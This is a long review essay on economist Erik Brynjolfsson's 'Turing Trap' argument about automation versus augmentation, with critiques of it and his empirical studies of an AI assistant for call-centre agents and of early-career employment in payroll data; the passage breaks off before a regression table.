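# Erik Brynjolfsson on the Turing Trap and the Economic Effects of AI

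## The Second Machine Age and the Turing Trap argument

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford University, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. He has studied computers, productivity and the organisation of work since his doctoral thesis at MIT. His best-known claim about artificial intelligence is that machines built to imitate people tend to replace them, which concentrates wealth and power, while machines that extend what people can do spread both more widely. He also has a business interest in AI. *Workhelix*, a page by the investor AI Fund, lists him and his long-time co-author Andrew McAfee as co-founders and co-chairmen of Workhelix, a company that advises large firms on adopting AI. According to MIT News, the company breaks a client's jobs down into tasks and scores each one for its suitability for AI.

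The claim rests on economists' distinction between substitutes and complements. A restaurant that buys a dishwashing machine needs fewer hours of washing up from its staff, so the machine is a substitute for the person at the sink. If it buys a second oven that lets its cook make sixteen meals an hour instead of ten, an hour of cooking becomes worth more to the owner, so the oven and the cook are complements. *Automation* means using a machine to do a task a person was doing, so the machine substitutes for labour. *Augmentation* means using a machine to let people do more, or do new things, so the machine complements labour.

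### Bounty and spread

Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave the background to the argument in *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They argue that a second machine age is multiplying mental power, much as the first, which began with the steam engine, multiplied muscle power. They call one consequence "bounty", meaning that people can buy more, better and more varied goods at lower prices, since a digital good costs almost nothing to copy. The other is "spread", the widening gap in income and wealth. They trace spread to demand moving from less skilled to more skilled workers and from labour to capital, and to markets in which a single superstar can now serve everybody. Because bounty does not cancel spread, total wealth can grow for years while the typical worker earns no more.

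Brynjolfsson and McAfee advised people to race with the machine and not against it. In a November 2022 conversation with the economist Anton Korinek, transcribed in Brookings' *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson traced that contrast to an earlier book he wrote with McAfee. His 2022 essay gives a reason to doubt that the winners would keep paying taxes to compensate the losers, which would be the obvious remedy if spread were only a matter of who gets what.

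### From wages to power

Brynjolfsson (2022) named *The Turing Trap* after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to call a machine intelligent if its answers could pass for a person's. He uses "human-like AI" to mean AI designed to match what people can already do. He avoids "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions, and even a 1970s pocket calculator is better at multiplication than any person.

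Both automation and augmentation raise output per hour of work, and Brynjolfsson welcomes automation for dangerous and dull jobs, but the two differ in who gets the gain. An employer will pay for an hour of labour at most what that hour adds to output. If a machine can do the same task, nobody will pay the worker much more than the machine costs, and the gain goes to the machine's owner. A machine that complements workers makes each hour of their labour add more to output, which raises the most an employer will pay. Brynjolfsson thinks augmentation has mattered far more than automation over most of the past two centuries, which would explain why median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines, for example, let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour, but demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

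The argument moves from wages to power by considering who holds knowledge. Historically, most of the knowledge needed for production has been in people's heads, and no one person can know enough to run even a medium-sized business. Much of this knowledge is *tacit* know-how, which comes with practice and is hard to write down. A firm can hire someone who has it but cannot take it from her, in practice or in law. But a firm can own *codified* knowledge, which people can write down, teach from texts or copy into a machine. It can also transfer this knowledge and collect it in one place.

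The next step in Brynjolfsson's argument comes from incomplete contracts theory, developed by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore. Brynjolfsson worked with Hart as a graduate student. No contract covers everything, and when something comes up that it leaves out, whoever owns the key asset decides what happens to it and can threaten to withdraw it. Controlling an asset that others cannot do without therefore brings both a higher income and a voice in decisions. For example, a technician who alone knows how to keep a production line running can threaten to withhold that knowledge. Once it is in the company's software, the company controls it and she loses that bargaining power.

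The Turing Trap is a state in which people replaced by machines have lost the bargaining power to improve their position. A fully automated economy could, in principle, share its output widely, but people whose labor is no longer needed would depend on the decisions of those who control the machines. They could not gain leverage by striking, because production would continue without them. Concentrated economic power also tends to bring political power, and with it the means to block redistribution. In 2022, Korinek put it to Brynjolfsson that work is a burden and AI could free people from it. Brynjolfsson replied that many people find meaning in work, but his main point was that support is precarious when it depends on the generosity of the powerful.

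Some of these links are stronger than others. The wage effect is standard economics. On ownership, Brynjolfsson hedges, saying that codification allows power to concentrate but does not force it to. The political link has the least support, resting on a saying attributed to the judge Louis Brandeis and an analogy with free trade. Economists had promised that the winners from trade would compensate the losers, and the winners reneged once they were powerful, which is good evidence that promises of compensation fail. But the losers then fed a populist backlash that brought in tariffs. They had evidently kept enough political power to change policy, so the analogy is poor evidence that the losers stay trapped.

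### Why the pull is towards automation

Brynjolfsson argues that the market can favor automation even if augmentation creates more value, because the people who choose between them don't bear all the harm their choice causes. When workers lose their livelihoods, their towns also suffer from problems such as crime and addiction, which don't appear in the employer's accounts. Three groups also have their own reasons to prefer automation.

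Technologists like to work on tasks that people already do because they know those tasks can be done. It is also easier for a professor to give a graduate student such a task than to think of one that neither people nor machines have ever done. Managers see labour as the largest item in the budget. Using a machine for an existing task leaves the rest of the business unchanged, and the saving is easy to measure. In McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?* (2026), Brynjolfsson described a chief financial officer who told him that her firm had to get better at measuring the return on AI, and proposed to do it by counting the reduction in staff in each department. Policymakers tax income from labour more heavily than income from capital.

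Brynjolfsson offers two thought experiments meant to show what people lose through this preference. In the first, Dædalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, builds machines 3,500 years ago that do all the work of his fellow Greeks: herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts, and chanting over the sick. Output per hour rises sharply and everyone has leisure. Yet the Greeks live nowhere near as well or as long as people do now, because goods like clay pots add only limited value to their lives, even when free. Most of the value created since then came from goods that even ancient kings could not buy. Brynjolfsson adds that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

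In the second thought experiment, Jeff Bezos "automated" bookshops in the 1990s by putting robots at the tills, which would have cut costs a little. The real Amazon instead changed how customers find, judge and receive books, and offered a selection no shop could stock.

The bookshop example supports a sound point about management but reveals little about labour, because a redesigned business can also employ fewer people than the one it displaces. In the Greek thought experiment, the list of automated jobs omits one that ancient Greece did have, which is Dædalus's own job of inventing. Machines that could invent as well as weave would not have left the Greeks with clay pots. The experiment therefore shows that new goods are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones, but it shows that human-like machines are a poor route to wealth only if we assume they cannot invent.

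### Who owns what the worker knows

Three years later, Brynjolfsson returned to the ownership link with the economist Zoë Hitzig in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, that no planner can collect the knowledge an economy depends on because it is scattered among people on the spot. They then consider what follows if AI can collect it.

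Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two of its cafés. Each party decides how much effort to invest, and then they bargain over the proceeds. A manager's expected return on extra effort is a weighted average of what that effort adds in three situations: all three parties together (weight 1/3), the manager with headquarters only (1/6), and the manager on her own (1/2).

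Ignoring local knowledge for now, assume that running both cafés jointly multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and that alone she can realise a fraction α of what she would achieve with headquarters. If headquarters owns the shops, her middle term grows from 1/6 to λ/6, but she has no fallback. If she owns her shop, the term stays at 1/6 and she has a fallback worth α/2. Central ownership therefore motivates her more when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always invests more when it owns more, so this condition is enough for centralisation to be better. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to add more than 60 per cent to the value of her effort to meet it.

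Now suppose each shop is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that this knowledge stays in her head. Headquarters cannot use the second shop without the second manager, so owning both brings it no extra gain when it deals with the first. Ownership changes only the manager's fallback, and the total is larger when she owns the shop. This is Hayek's conclusion, derived from property rights. Once AI codifies what she knows, headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, and the first case applies again. Hayek's shopkeeper knew which customer was loyal to which flavour of ice cream, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that Walmart can now work this out remotely from its till data.

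They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. In slides of the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) cite rising concentration in retail, finance and utilities as early evidence. This is weak evidence that AI is the cause, because concentration was rising long before language models arrived. They also describe a more interesting feedback loop, in which people who expect to lose control of what they learn have less reason to learn it, and this weakens their position further.

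"The Turing Trap" (2022) warned about machines that imitate people, whereas the chapter focuses on who can own workers' knowledge. In its café model, once a manager's knowledge has moved into something headquarters can own, it hardly matters whether the AI replaces her or advises her. Even a tool that augments a novice can do so by codifying an expert's knowledge.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto responds directly to the chapter. He observes that much tacit knowledge sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local café often works from a written manual. AI could therefore give franchisees knowledge that only the franchiser used to have. It could also let one person do the work of a department, and it is spreading fast. By late 2024, 40 per cent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Hitzig and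 Brynjolfsson had anticipated part of this argument. In their slides, they answer "maybe" and add that single AI agents seem to outperform complicated teams of agents, though this finding about software is weak evidence about firms.

The better reply, which neither side spells out, is that an employer usually owns the records of its employees' work and can train a system on them, while a franchisee has no such access to the franchiser's files. The decentralisation Goldfarb describes would therefore have to come from AI that outsiders sell to everyone, and he says himself that it depends on competition between AI developers.

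Codification may also be harder than the model assumes. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) reviews research on how organisations reuse knowledge and finds that making it available does not ensure that others can apply it, since they often lack the context in which it arose. If so, the expert keeps some of her bargaining power even after the firm has copied her methods.

### One worker's substitute, another's complement

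Goldfarb had earlier challenged the other half of the theory, the distinction between automation and augmentation. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automating a rare skill can augment everyone who lacks it.

In their model, a product needs equal amounts of two tasks, a skilled one that only skilled workers do well and an easy one that anyone can do. Every worker has two hours, and a skilled worker who spends one on each task makes one unit, worth 1. Anyone can earn *w* an hour in self-employment. Dividing the tasks loses a fraction *β* of output through poor coordination. If an AI can do the skilled task at a cost of *c* per unit, every worker can spend both hours on the easy task, which leaves 2(1−*β*)(1−*c*) per worker after paying for the AI.

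With *w* = 0.3, *β* = 0.4, *c* = 0.25 and two unskilled workers for each skilled one, the skilled worker earns between 0.6 and 1 before the AI, depending on how well she bargains, and the unskilled workers earn 0.6 each outside the trade. With the AI, all three earn 0.9 each in the trade. The unskilled workers' pay rises by half, the skilled worker may lose a little, and total pay in the trade rises from at most 1 to 2.7. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. If there are no unskilled workers to enter the trade, the only effect left is the skilled worker's loss, which is Brynjolfsson's trap. The firm need not install the AI to cause this loss, since the threat of installing it weakens her bargaining position.

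London taxi drivers are their clearest case. Drivers spent three or four years memorising the city's streets, and then phones let anyone navigate them. Taxi drivers' wages fell. But the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone. This comparison shows that the trade opened to more people, but not how many hours they work or how much they earn.

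The other half of their argument is a stronger objection to Brynjolfsson's. Personal computers and the internet did things people could not do, which makes them augmentation by his standard, yet both widened inequality. They complemented educated workers who were already well paid, while computers displaced middle-wage clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a technology's effect on inequality depends on whose skills it replaces and whose it complements.

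Brynjolfsson had granted much of this before they published. In the talk with Korinek he said that a substitute at one level of a system may be a complement at another, and in an endnote to the essay he conceded that the distinction "can be trickier in practice". He concluded that governments should use broad incentives, such as taxes, to reward whatever turns out to augment people, rather than sort technologies into good and bad. This keeps his policy workable, but it does less to support his appeal to engineers to adopt new benchmarks, because engineers who cannot tell which kind of tool they are building cannot aim for the better kind.

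The argument about ownership survives the objection. The Turing Transformation raises workers' pay only because the AI is cheap. In the example above, a sole supplier could double its price from 0.25 to 0.5, and the unskilled workers would again earn 0.6, the same as without the AI. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have the market power to do this, which is the central question for Brynjolfsson.

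### What machines could not do in 2022

The essay came out months before ChatGPT, and several of its premises have since failed. One was that it is easier to build machines that outdo people in new domains than machines that match them at ordinary tasks. Language models learn from what people have written, and they quickly and cheaply learned to do much ordinary office work, such as drafting, summarising, translating and coding. Imitating people at such work is no longer the harder task, which undercuts Brynjolfsson's claim that firms that automate are choosing the more difficult option. It also makes his fear more pressing, since replacing workers has become easy.

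He also relied on a 2018 study of 950 occupations, in which he, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock found none where machine learning could do every task. His example was the radiologist, who has twenty-six tasks besides reading mammograms, including coordinating a care plan with other doctors. The study predates today's systems, and a good deal of that work is reading and writing, which language models now do. Comforting a frightened patient isn't that kind of work, and neither are the essay's physical examples, such as picking the ripest blueberry. In September 2025, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson still counted perception, dexterity and the "long tail" of rare cases among the limits of AI.

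The argument depends most on its premise about invention. AI systems now produce original mathematics, and Brynjolfsson described senior programmers in 2026 as people who direct fleets of AI agents, defining the problem and judging the result. A modern Dædalus could therefore automate a fair part of his own job, which weakens the Greek thought experiment.

The remedy depends on these premises even though the warning does not. Augmentation protects workers only while they still do some necessary task, whereas the more machines can do, the fewer people hold an asset that production requires. Korinek argued in 2022 that when a product takes several steps, automating some of them makes the remaining human steps more valuable, but automating the last one makes people superfluous, so the trap may be unavoidable in the long run. Brynjolfsson largely agreed, but he expected people to stay indispensable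 for a few decades and did not think losing that position was the challenge of "2022 or even 2030". After that, he replied, societies would need institutions that keep political power with people whose labour nobody requires. He called this "very tricky" and did not say what the institutions would look like. By March 2026 he sounded less patient, calling the risk of extreme economic and political concentration "very real" on the current path in an email quoted by HotAir's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026).

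## The call-centre study: who gained from an AI assistant

Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation raises the question of which workers gain from an AI tool that advises them but leaves the decisions to them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced such a tool. It raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The newest and least skilled agents gained far more, and the best gained almost nothing.

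The employer, a Fortune 500 company, sells business software to small American firms. Its agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by text chat, from lost passwords to payroll tax. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what is wrong. Agents earn an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets. Managers estimate that the bonuses make up 20 to 40 per cent of take-home pay.

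The tool ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. During a chat it displayed suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Only the agent saw them, and she could send, edit or ignore them. Agents followed 38 per cent of the suggestions on average.

### Comparing agents with and without the tool

The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent had to attend a three-hour online session first. Only two people ran these sessions, on top of their other work, and the company had capped the number of agents it would pay to include. Members of the same team therefore got the tool in different months. In October 2020 about 5 per cent of a team's active members had it, and by January 2021 about 70 per cent did.

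This staggering allows a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an agent's results after she gets the tool with the change over the same months among agents who do not have it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated

$$y_{it} = \delta_t + \alpha_i + \beta\, AI_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \epsilon_{it}$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of issues agent *i* resolves per hour in month *t*. The term $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affects everyone that month, such as tax season, $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between agents, $X_{it}$ accounts for months on the job, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. $AI_{it}$ is 1 once the agent has the tool and 0 before, so β measures the tool's effect.

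The controls matter because managers decided who got the tool first, and the agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did. Without controls for individual agents and their tenure, the estimated gain, β, is 0.47 issues an hour. With them it falls to 0.30, which is 15 per cent of the earlier average of 1.97. More than a third of the raw difference therefore came from who received the tool and when.

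If managers favoured agents who were about to improve anyway, 0.30 is still too high. A randomised trial would settle this, and the company ran one with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no data identifying its control group. They did find that output jumped in the first month of use, which gradual improvement would not produce. They also re-estimated the effect using the date when an agent's team first got the tool, which should depend less on that agent's prospects, and the estimated gain rose to 0.55.

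The results barely changed between the 2023 working paper and the published version. In the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,179 agents and found an average productivity gain of 14 per cent, with a gain of 34 per cent for novices and low-skilled workers. The published version adds analyses of rare problems and of the agents' English.

### A newcomer and a veteran

Before the tool arrived, agents took on an average of 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82 per cent of them, or 1.97 an hour. Afterwards they took on almost 2.8. The share they resolved rose by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change, and customer satisfaction scores did not change. The average gain was therefore in speed, as chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once.

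Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the agents had the tool. With it, agents in the lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues an hour, a gain of 36 per cent. Those in the top fifth showed no significant change in output, while their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Tenure mattered separately from skill, with agents in their first month gaining 0.7 issues an hour and those with more than a year's experience gaining nothing.

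A new agent at this company resolves about 1.8 issues an hour, or 14 a day if she spends eight hours on chats. Without the tool, she reaches 2.5 an hour, or 20 a day, after eight to ten months. With it, she reaches that rate in two months and passes three an hour, or 24 a day, after five. If a colleague in the top fifth already resolves three an hour (an assumed figure), the tool leaves him at 24 a day, with slightly lower customer satisfaction. She starts ten issues a day behind him and, with the tool, catches up within half a year.

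Some of this convergence could be luck evening out, since agents who rank low after a few bad months tend to recover without any help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked by plotting the raw output of the top, middle and bottom thirds. All three rose after the tool arrived, whereas the top third would have fallen if luck were the only cause. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still account for part of the gap between the groups.

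The work also became more pleasant. The tone of customers' messages, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, improved by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter from about 6 per cent of chats. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving fell by around 10 percentage points from 25 per cent. The turnover figure is the least reliable, because an agent leaves only once and the researchers could not compare the same person before and after getting the tool. The company may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay.

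### How expert habits reach novices

The tool's supplier had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents ask more questions before they offer a fix, and know how to calm an angry customer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the model learned these tacit habits from the chats and suggested them to novices. The best agents gained little because the suggestions were based on methods they already used. The quality of their work may have slipped because the suggestions distracted them, or because accepting an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one.

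The text of the chats fits this account. Among agents using the tool, the similarity between messages by high-skilled and low-skilled agents rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Even one agent's own chats from different months score only 0.67, and the rise closed about half the gap to that level. Low-skilled agents changed their writing more than high-skilled agents did. The time savings also fit. They were largest, at 14 per cent, on moderately rare problems, which appeared often enough in the training data for the model to be useful, though any one agent had met few of them.

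The tool's occasional crashes helped test whether agents had learned from it or were only following its suggestions. During crashes, agents who had been using the tool still finished chats 15 to 25 per cent faster than before they first had it. This benefit grew with months of exposure, and it appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start but not among those who had mostly ignored them. This pattern suggests that agents had learned from the tool. The size of the gain is harder to believe, because it exceeds the 10 to 15 per cent gain when the tool was working. Crashes were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the chats during them may have been easier.

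Expert habits probably don't explain the whole gain either. GPT-3 could already write idiomatic American English, and the agents' English became more fluent, especially in the Philippines. The tool also saved them from searching for documents. The researchers had no version trained without the top agents' chats for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the 15 per cent gain came from those agents, which makes it hard to work out what to pay them for their contribution.

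### Paying the people who train the tool

Top agents supplied the best examples for the model but gained almost nothing from it. They may even lose money. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise bonus targets when too many agents meet them, so top agents could face higher targets if their recorded chats help newcomers improve. In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted that top workers generally are not paid for the training data they provide. In the published version, they put more weight on effort. Top agents increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop devising new answers, later versions of the model will have less to learn from.

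Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that AI assistants make expert agents more valuable, because an expert's answer now helps the customer she is serving and also spreads through the organisation. He argued that firms should therefore reward people for the future value of their knowledge. People using call centres with such assistants had told him that they no longer needed to hire as many highly skilled agents, because the less skilled were doing almost as well. He called this "very short-sighted". He had made the same case for experts when discussing the working paper in Employee Benefit News' *Generative AI boosts worker productivity 14%, study finds*, where he suggested that firms might put a higher premium on them.

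A firm has more reason to take this advice when its problems change quickly. If each software release creates new faults, the firm needs people who can work out the first solutions. One manager reported that some call centres already assign skilled agents to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. But the product in this study was fairly stable, and old chats stay useful for a long time when the questions repeat. The company already holds those chats, so the expert is in a weaker position than Brynjolfsson's advice implies.

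The study cannot show whether agents as a group gained, because it has no data on wages or hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could handle the same number of issues with 12 per cent fewer hours of work, but better service might lead customers to ask for more help. Payroll records, which Brynjolfsson used in his later work, are better suited to showing whether agents gained overall.

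### Who gains in other workplaces

The call-centre study was not randomised, but Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has run a randomised experiment. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that for four weeks in early 2024 the company gave 2,895 of 5,940 customer-service agents, chosen at random, a tool that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Among agents whose earlier ratings were in the lowest fifth, access to the tool raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. In the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and slightly more customers came back with the same problem. Agents with the tool were compared with agents who had similar earlier ratings but no tool, so a rebound from bad luck cannot explain the difference.

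Chats in the experiment became only 1.1 per cent shorter on average, against 8.5 per cent in the call-centre study, and agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The tool did not reduce the share of customers who returned within three days. With the tool, weaker agents pleased customers more but did not solve more of their problems, probably because Alibaba's rules fixed which remedies they could offer. The top agents spent longer away in other chats, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted their routines, though the evidence is only suggestive.

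A smaller experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas found a similar benefit. It followed 138 service agents for a year, and AI suggestions helped them as much as nearly five months on the job would have, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*. In the call-centre study, agents with two months' tenure and the AI tool did as well as agents with more than six months' tenure and no tool.

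Evidence from programming is more divided. The economist Alex Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that in randomised trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, an AI coding assistant raised completed code submissions by 26 per cent, and less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, tracked AI-written code in public projects by about 100,000 American developers and found that experienced developers gained more. The newest developers used AI for 37 per cent of their code and the most experienced for 27 per cent, but at the average rate of use, senior developers' output rose by 6.2 per cent, while early-career developers showed no significant gain. This study counted contributions without judging their quality. Because its developers chose how much AI to use, the trials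 are better evidence of cause, though they tested an earlier kind of tool.

The kind of tool may explain much of the disagreement. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) contrasts the call-centre study with an experiment on 40 sales agents, in which a chatbot took over part of the work and the skilled agents gained more. It argues that AI that assists workers as they work favours novices, whereas AI that takes over part of the work favours experts, who can spend the time they save on harder cases. Newer coding agents are closer to the sales chatbot, because they carry out whole tasks for a developer to check. A study summarised in RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* found that experienced developers accepted such agents' code more often than novices did, the opposite of the pattern with tools that complete a line as the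 developer types.

Developers can accept more code without producing more, but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) still found larger effects among less active developers across three generations of tools, including agents. Less active developers may be skilled, though, and simply busy with other things.

Novices also do worse when they have to judge the advice themselves. In a five-month experiment that Imas describes, 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs received either a business assistant built on GPT-4 or a standard guide. The assistant raised results by about 15 per cent at businesses that were already doing well and lowered them by 8 to 10 per cent at those already struggling. A shopkeeper may take months to discover that advice was bad, whereas a support agent finds out from the customer within minutes.

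## The payroll study of early-career jobs

The call-centre study lacked evidence on hiring, so Brynjolfsson turned to payroll records with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, two researchers at his Stanford lab. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* first came out in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the data to June 2026. In it, they report six facts about American employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They see no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 per cent below where it would be had it kept pace with employment of the same age group in other jobs. They call these workers canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas, but they don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause of the shortfall.

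### Sorting jobs by exposure to AI

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues follow the firms that used ADP in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Because the set of firms is fixed, gaining or losing ADP clients cannot affect the headcount.

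*AI exposure* is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. The main measure comes from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to rate each occupation's tasks. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations. Software developers and customer-service representatives are also in the top fifth, while home health aides are near the bottom. Each fifth contains the same number of occupations, but in November 2022 the top fifth held 38 per cent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample and the bottom fifth held 6 per cent.

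ADP has other ties to the lab. It belongs to the lab's corporate affiliate programme and sponsors a separate research project there. In a 2025 press release, ADP also named the lab as its collaborator on the monthly National Employment Report. ADP may review the paper to keep confidential information out, but the stated terms give it no veto over findings. A bigger problem is that outsiders can download results by occupation but cannot rerun the analysis, because the underlying records are private.

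### Where the 19 per cent comes from

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent. This first of the six facts rules out mass displacement in these firms so far.

The second fact is that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

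About half of the 19 per cent is growth that exposed occupations missed, rather than jobs they lost. The measure can also count one person twice, since a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and becomes a care worker lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in the others. Exposed jobs made up 57 per cent of this age group's employment, so an 11 per cent fall in those jobs reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in other jobs offset about 4 of them. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by a net 1.9 per cent, while employment in every older age group grew.

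The third fact is that the gap keeps widening, though more slowly than the changing headline figures suggest. Earlier versions reported 13 per cent with data to July 2025 and 16 per cent with data to September 2025. Those figures came from regressions that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removed the effect of problems common to the whole firm. The 19 per cent is the raw comparison, which stood at 15 per cent in July 2025. The raw gap therefore grew by four points in eleven months, rather than the six points implied by comparing 13 with 19.

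Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the raw figure because it requires no modelling choices, though it controls only for age. They changed the headline figure in the same revision that improved the matching of job titles to occupations. After this, the within-firm estimates still pointed the same way but varied more with the choice of sample. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they grant that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

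The Stanford Digital Economy Lab and ADP now publish monthly readings on a Canaries Dashboard. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 per cent lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. It was the 34th consecutive month of such declines, though the fall was smaller than the 4.3 per cent Richardson had reported for June. Employment of the same age group in the least exposed jobs was flat over the year in both months. These twelve-month changes measure how fast the gap is growing and cannot be compared with the 19 per cent. The lab, which last updated the dashboard on 21 October 2026, also reports fainter signs of the same pattern among workers up to 34. Young women are more exposed than young men, with 65 per cent of them in the two most exposed groups of occupations, compared with about 51 per cent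 of men.

### Fewer hires at the same pay

The fourth fact is that the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than from more people leaving. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in less exposed ones. Layoffs would have raised that rate. Young people who already had these jobs have mostly kept them. The decline in hiring has instead hurt those looking for a first one, who do not appear in payroll records.

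A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this divergence without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later and need firms to be hiring then. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, though that younger sample is small and volatile.

The sixth fact is that changes in base pay have differed little by exposure to AI. Starting salaries for young recruits also show no clear relationship with exposure. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations, and wages may adjust slowly. The pay data also cover only people who were hired. The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) follows graduates by their field of study and finds that employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage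 points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Firms can therefore hold salaries steady while the people they no longer hire earn less elsewhere.

### Where AI automates and where it assists

The fifth fact comes closest to testing the argument of "The Turing Trap". Exposure alone doesn't show whether AI replaces people or helps them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies what people ask the AI model Claude to do. The index counts a use as automation if the user hands over a whole task, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude. The payroll paper now calls augmentation "complementary use".

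For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automation in an occupation. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use had no detectable association with young workers' employment. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2 points higher for each additional standard deviation of complementary use.

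This is what Brynjolfsson's theory predicts about automation, but complementary use is associated with gains only for experienced workers, not young ones. The measure is also crude. If a paralegal has Claude draft a letter and spends the time saved on a harder case, that use counts as automation, although she keeps her job and may do it better. The index also covers only existing tasks, as Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge, but he expects the greatest benefits of augmentation to come from new kinds of work.

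They suggest that AI substitutes for the codified knowledge that graduates bring from their courses and complements the tacit knowledge of experienced workers. Using indices of the schooling and experience each occupation requires, they find that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge matters more, while older workers' employment grew faster where tacit knowledge matters more. Only the second pattern remains statistically significant after they account for how many graduates an occupation employs.

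Evidence from customer service makes this account harder to accept. In the call-centre study, an AI assistant passed on experts' tacit habits and newcomers gained most, which should make experience less valuable to employers. Yet the dashboard shows that employment of customer-service representatives has fallen markedly in the two youngest age groups and grown in the older ones. Firms may need fewer novices because each one works faster, or newer chatbots may now answer the easy questions that novices used to learn from. The payroll records cannot distinguish between these explanations.

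### Rival explanations

To test other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, running this regression separately for each age group:

$$\Delta E_o = a + \sum_{q=2}^{5} b_q Q_{oq} + c\,Z_o + u_o$$

Here $\Delta E_o$ is the percentage change in employment in occupation *o* from November 2022 to June 2026, $Q_{oq}$ is 1 if the occupation belongs to exposure fifth *q* and 0 otherwise, and $Z_o$ stands for whatever else they hold constant. The coefficient $b_5$ gives the gap between the most and least exposed fifths. It is a slightly different comparison from the one behind the 19 per cent. For 22- to 25-year-olds it comes out as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

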